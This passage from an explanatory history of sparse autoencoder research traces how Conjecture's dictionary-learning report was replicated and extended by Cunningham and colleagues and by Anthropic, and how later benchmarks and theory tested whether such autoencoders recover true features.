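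This time, the plots for the language model looked much more like those for the artificial data. The researchers very tentatively estimated that the layer had 512 to 1,024 features, or 8 to 16 per neuron, whereas the earlier estimate had implied at least 100 per neuron. They suspected that the original plots had looked so different because the autoencoders were severely undertrained.

That diagnosis fits the doubts about dead neurons, but the update didn't test it separately. The researchers had also changed the size of the model, the number of features per dimension and the frequencies of the features, and any of these changes could have brought the plots closer together. *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* provides mixed evidence from a model with a residual stream of 32 dimensions. With further training, noticeably more dictionary elements reached a similarity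 above 0.9 with an element of a larger dictionary. But average agreement between the dictionaries rose so slowly that it was unclear whether they would ever fully converge.

In the update, Sharkey and colleagues also labelled a sample of dictionary elements by what they responded to, and estimated that roughly 600 features were monosemantic and easy to label. These included "Greek letters", "Commas after numbers" and "Period after Mr, Mrs, Dr". Other elements responded to more than one thing. One responded to "Eqs", short for equations, and to fragments of words about the brain. Another responded to a score of zero upvotes and to the word "my", and a third to "rational" and to the concept of a terrorist. About 19 of the 31 labels in the slides describe a single recognizable thing. The same share of a 1,024-element dictionary would be about 630, close to the researchers' estimate.

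The researchers based these labels on the text that activated each element most strongly, so the labels share the weakness of most of Yun and colleagues' labels for BERT. The researchers also had not yet shown that their elements were more monosemantic than single neurons or random directions, and they listed that comparison as a next step.

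## How the method was taken up in 2023 and tested again up to 2026

Conjecture's code was proprietary, so other researchers had to rebuild the artificial-data experiment before they could check it. Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, who also publishes as Logan Smith, did so in early June 2023 and put their code online. They replicated the main result and compared their plots of feature recovery, dead neurons and agreement between dictionaries with the originals. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated it. Within six months the finding was fairly secure, at least for data generated the same way. It was still doubtful whether the method worked on language models, because the original researchers' April update had shown promise only on a tiny one.

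### Features in a public language model

In July, Logan Riggs (2023) applied the method to Pythia-70M, a small, publicly available language model, in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. Riggs trained two autoencoders separately on the 2,048 neurons of one MLP layer and compared their dictionaries. Like Conjecture, Riggs took agreement between dictionaries as a sign of success, and considered an element probably a real feature if it had a near-identical counterpart in the other dictionary. Riggs counted more than 600 such features and expected that 8,000 to 16,000 were learnable.

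One feature responds to the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Riggs tested it on more than the examples that activated it most strongly. The sign in "$ 100 billion tariff" activated it only faintly, at 0.14 compared with 5 for a clear case. Adding the word "sold" sharply lowered the activation, while mathematical words raised it. Subtracting the feature from the model's activations seemed to change the model's predictions only for LaTeX-related text. The feature also drew on between 3 and 80 neurons, depending on the threshold, so the autoencoder had not just copied a neuron that was already monosemantic.

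Riggs then spent about two minutes on each of the 70 best-matched elements and looked at some with poorer matches. The poorer matches tended to look more polysemantic, and most were dead. But after training more dictionaries on more data, Riggs found meaningful features in one dictionary that another had missed. A close match is therefore decent evidence that a feature is real, but not finding one is only weak evidence against it.

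### Comparing the features with other directions

Cunningham and Riggs went on to write a paper with Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey, who supervised the project. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and the larger Pythia-410M. They kept the single hidden layer, the ReLU and the L1 penalty, but stopped dividing the penalty by the dictionary size. They also tied the weights, which means that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder:

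c = ReLU(Mx + b), x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of M is a dictionary element. Tying the encoder and decoder weights halves the memory the autoencoder needs, and it reflects the expectation that the same direction should both detect and represent a feature. Tying did not worsen results on the residual stream, but it sometimes did on MLP activations.

To measure interpretability, Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 read five text fragments that strongly activated a direction and write an explanation of it. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the activations on ten other fragments, half strongly activating and half random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. In each layer, they scored 150 dictionary elements and the same number of directions from each of four alternatives: the residual stream's own coordinates, random directions, principal component analysis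 and independent component analysis.

The dictionary elements scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers, but only about as well as independent component analysis in layer 4, and they had almost no advantage in the last layer. Scores varied even within an early layer. Among the first five elements of the layer 1 dictionary, one for the number 5 scored 0.57, one for legal terms scored 0.19, and one that GPT-4 explained as "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which means that explanation was useless.

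Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model does. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a model should continue with "Bob". They ran Pythia-410M on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", recorded how active each feature was, and copied those values, a few features at a time, into a run on the original sentence. They needed fewer features than principal components to bring the predictions equally close to those for the Vanessa sentence. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty (α = 0) had no such advantage, which suggests that the penalty made the difference.

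The reconstructions still lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's output, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40, roughly equivalent to choosing among 40 equally likely next tokens instead of 25. On MLP layers, so many units died that a dictionary with twice as many elements as neurons could have fewer usable elements than neurons. The team also found no sign of the loss stickiness that Conjecture had hoped to use for choosing settings. As α rose, the reconstruction steadily got worse and the activations sparser, with no bend in the trend to indicate the right value. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to split activations into sparse features, but thought it would take many more experiments to confirm.

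### Anthropic's larger experiment

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) followed in October. The team studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 elements on it. Their autoencoders too had one hidden layer, a ReLU and an L1 penalty. They added a learned offset that the autoencoder subtracts from the input and adds back to the output, because such offsets had mattered in their tests on artificial data.

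The biggest change was the amount of data. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors, more than 500 times as many as Conjecture had stored, and found that more data made the features look sharper. Conjecture had treated dead neurons, units that had stopped firing, as a possible sign that a dictionary was large enough. Bricken and colleagues instead looked for them periodically during training and reset their encoder weights to match data points that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly.

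| | Conjecture | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | MLP activations | Residual stream | MLP activations |
| Training vectors | About 15 million | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| L1 penalty | Averaged over the dictionary | Summed | Summed |
| Encoder and decoder | Separate | Tied | Separate |
| Dead neurons | Left dead | Left dead | Reset during training |

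Bricken and colleagues argued that the encoder's single step, earlier a reason to expect failure, was an advantage. An iterative search might be too powerful and find features in the activations that the model itself cannot access. The encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the model at picking features out of superposition.

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, rated 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn saw examples from the whole range of activations, because looking only at the strongest can make a feature or neuron seem more interpretable than it is. The team took a score above 8 to mean quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. Ratings from a single team member are weak evidence, but features also did better in an automated test. Given an explanation of a feature, Anthropic's model Claude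 could tell with 74% accuracy which tokens the feature made more likely. Its accuracy for neurons was 58%, and guessing would give 50%.

The 4,096 features that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely preserved 79% of what the MLP layer contributed to the model's predictions, and a dictionary of 131,072 features preserved 94.5%. They also trained a second transformer that differed only in its random seed. For the typical feature, the best match in the second model had a correlation of 0.72 across the same texts, compared with 0.46 for the typical neuron. This makes it less likely that the features were accidents of one training run.

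None of this settled how to choose a dictionary. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number that would show whether an autoencoder was working, but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on inspecting features, on how often the features fired, on reconstruction error and on artificial data. Larger dictionaries also divided features more finely, and one had over a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. Conjecture had searched for the right dictionary size on the assumption that a layer has a fixed number of features, but there may be no right size if features keep splitting.

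Bricken and colleagues also gave up on building models without superposition, the alternative that Conjecture had been considering. Even when they allowed only one neuron to be active at a time, the neurons remained polysemantic. They explained why with the example of a model that has a single on-off neuron and predicts the next token in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favors the polysemantic neuron.

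### How much the report contributed

Cunningham and colleagues wrote that Conjecture's report had motivated their work and that they were building on it. Its influence on Anthropic is harder to judge, but it probably did more to raise the method's priority there than to supply the idea. Bricken and colleagues called their autoencoder similar to Conjecture's, but described the interim reports as independent responses to *Toy Models of Superposition*. This fits Tristan Hume's comment under the report that Anthropic was already training autoencoders for the same purpose. However, Trenton Bricken had given Conjecture comments on the report before it appeared. Bricken and colleagues also credited Sharkey, Braun and Millidge with concentrating on sparse autoencoders when Anthropic was exploring them as one of several approaches.

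Huben, who compared the two papers soon after they appeared, thought that both teams had followed the report's lead but did not know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. Huben regarded the similar results as a form of replication. Each paper also had a strength the other lacked. By Huben's estimate, Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 parameters outside its word embeddings, while the two Pythia models had 19 million and 300 million. But Anthropic trained its autoencoders on several hundred times as much data.

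Sharkey later estimated that the report had brought this line of research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. Sharkey also thought the two papers partly vindicated Conjecture's policy at the time, which was to publish quick, rough results. Sharkey has a stake in the answer, but the estimate is modest and fits the evidence that Anthropic would have arrived at the method anyway.

### Recovery on harder artificial data

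Neither paper could test the report's central claim, that training recovers the true features, because nobody knows the true features of a language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, returned to artificial data to test it. They pointed out that earlier tests, including Conjecture's, had used only about two features per dimension. They used 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, with about 20 active at a time. Like Conjecture, they measured recovery by cosine similarity.

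This is a much harder problem. By a rough calculation, the other active features gave a hidden unit a false reading about a sixth as large as a typical real signal in Conjecture's data, and about half as large in the new data. By Wright and Ma's bound, 245 dimensions were enough for Conjecture's data, and about 1,050 would be enough here. Fewer might also be enough, because the bound is sufficient but not necessary, but 100 dimensions is far below it.

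Korznikov and colleagues tested four newer designs that enforce sparsity without an L1 penalty. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest hidden activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so the number can vary between inputs. JumpReLU gives each unit a learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the first elements must also reconstruct the input on their own. Every dictionary had the correct number of elements and the correct target for how many should be active.

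When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. BatchTopK, for example, found only 3 of the 3,200 features with a similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues then varied how often each feature appeared, from about 1 in 16 data points to 1 in 300,000. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common, while all four designs explained about 71% of the variance.

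An autoencoder could again reconstruct the data well without recovering the features, as Conjecture had found when the penalty was too weak. This does not overturn the report's own result, because its L1 design was not among the four tested, and how it would do on these data is unknown. TopK's near-perfect score also shows that recovery at 32 features per dimension is possible, at least when all features are equally common.

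Korznikov and colleagues also questioned the evidence from real models. They trained autoencoders on Google's Gemma-2-2B in which each dictionary element had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for automated interpretability, while normal ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts in the model, they scored 0.73 and normal ones 0.72. Tests of this kind were among the main evidence in the papers of 2023. The restriction still leaves elements considerable room to move, since one with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can also have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that direction. But raising the minimum to 0.95 lowered the editing score only to 0.68.

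*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) includes the L1 design in a benchmark with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. Features actually occur together in this benchmark, because the program makes a new correlated draw for every data point. Some features can be active only if another is, as with "golden retriever" and "dog". The main recovery score pairs each dictionary element with a different true feature, so duplicates cannot inflate it as they could inflate MMCS.

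No design recovered the features perfectly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the hierarchy deeper, the L1 autoencoder did poorly on every measure. When they made feature strengths vary widely, the L1 autoencoder recovered the features' directions better than any other design, and they were not sure why. The feature strengths in Conjecture's data were spread evenly between 0 and 1 and also varied a lot relative to their average, so that data may have suited the L1 penalty.

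The benchmark deliberately puts autoencoders at a disadvantage by giving its standard dictionaries 4,096 elements, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size because they assume that dictionaries for real language models are always too small, and they acknowledge that it encourages an autoencoder to blend features. Conjecture's claim was about dictionaries at least as large as the true set of features, so the benchmark mostly tests a different situation. The ranking of designs is unsettled. Matryoshka recovered features best overall in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's tests, but worst of four designs when Korznikov and colleagues ran the same benchmark with their own settings and measured recovery by MMCS.

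### What theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved that an autoencoder generally fails to recover the true features in full unless they are extremely sparse. In one of their examples, three features point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), with strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The last two largely cancel, so the input is (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. No method could determine the true strengths from that input alone, because strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same input.

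In this example, the dictionary contains all three true directions and would have an MMCS of 1, but the strengths are wrong. Cui and colleagues proved that, for features arranged in opposite pairs or polygons, the true directions are always among the best solutions. They also proved that the true directions are the only best solution when the dictionary has the right size and the chance of two features being active together approaches zero. If features are active together more often, a wrong dictionary might reconstruct the data equally well.

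Their analysis leaves out the L1 penalty, which Conjecture relied on to choose between such dictionaries. The analysis therefore doesn't explain why Conjecture's autoencoder succeeded with about five features active at once, and it isn't evidence against that result.

### Where the approach stands

Korznikov and colleagues also cite two reports from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did worse than other methods on practical tasks. One came from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which was also giving research on sparse autoencoders lower priority. Korznikov and colleagues still present their own results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method.

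Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced the practical weakness on their artificial data. They used labeled data to train simple classifiers to detect when each of the 4,096 most common features was active. The classifiers reached an average F1 score of 0.97, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Since every feature in the benchmark is a fixed direction by design, they attribute the gap to the autoencoders and how they are trained, not to a flaw in the idea that features are directions.
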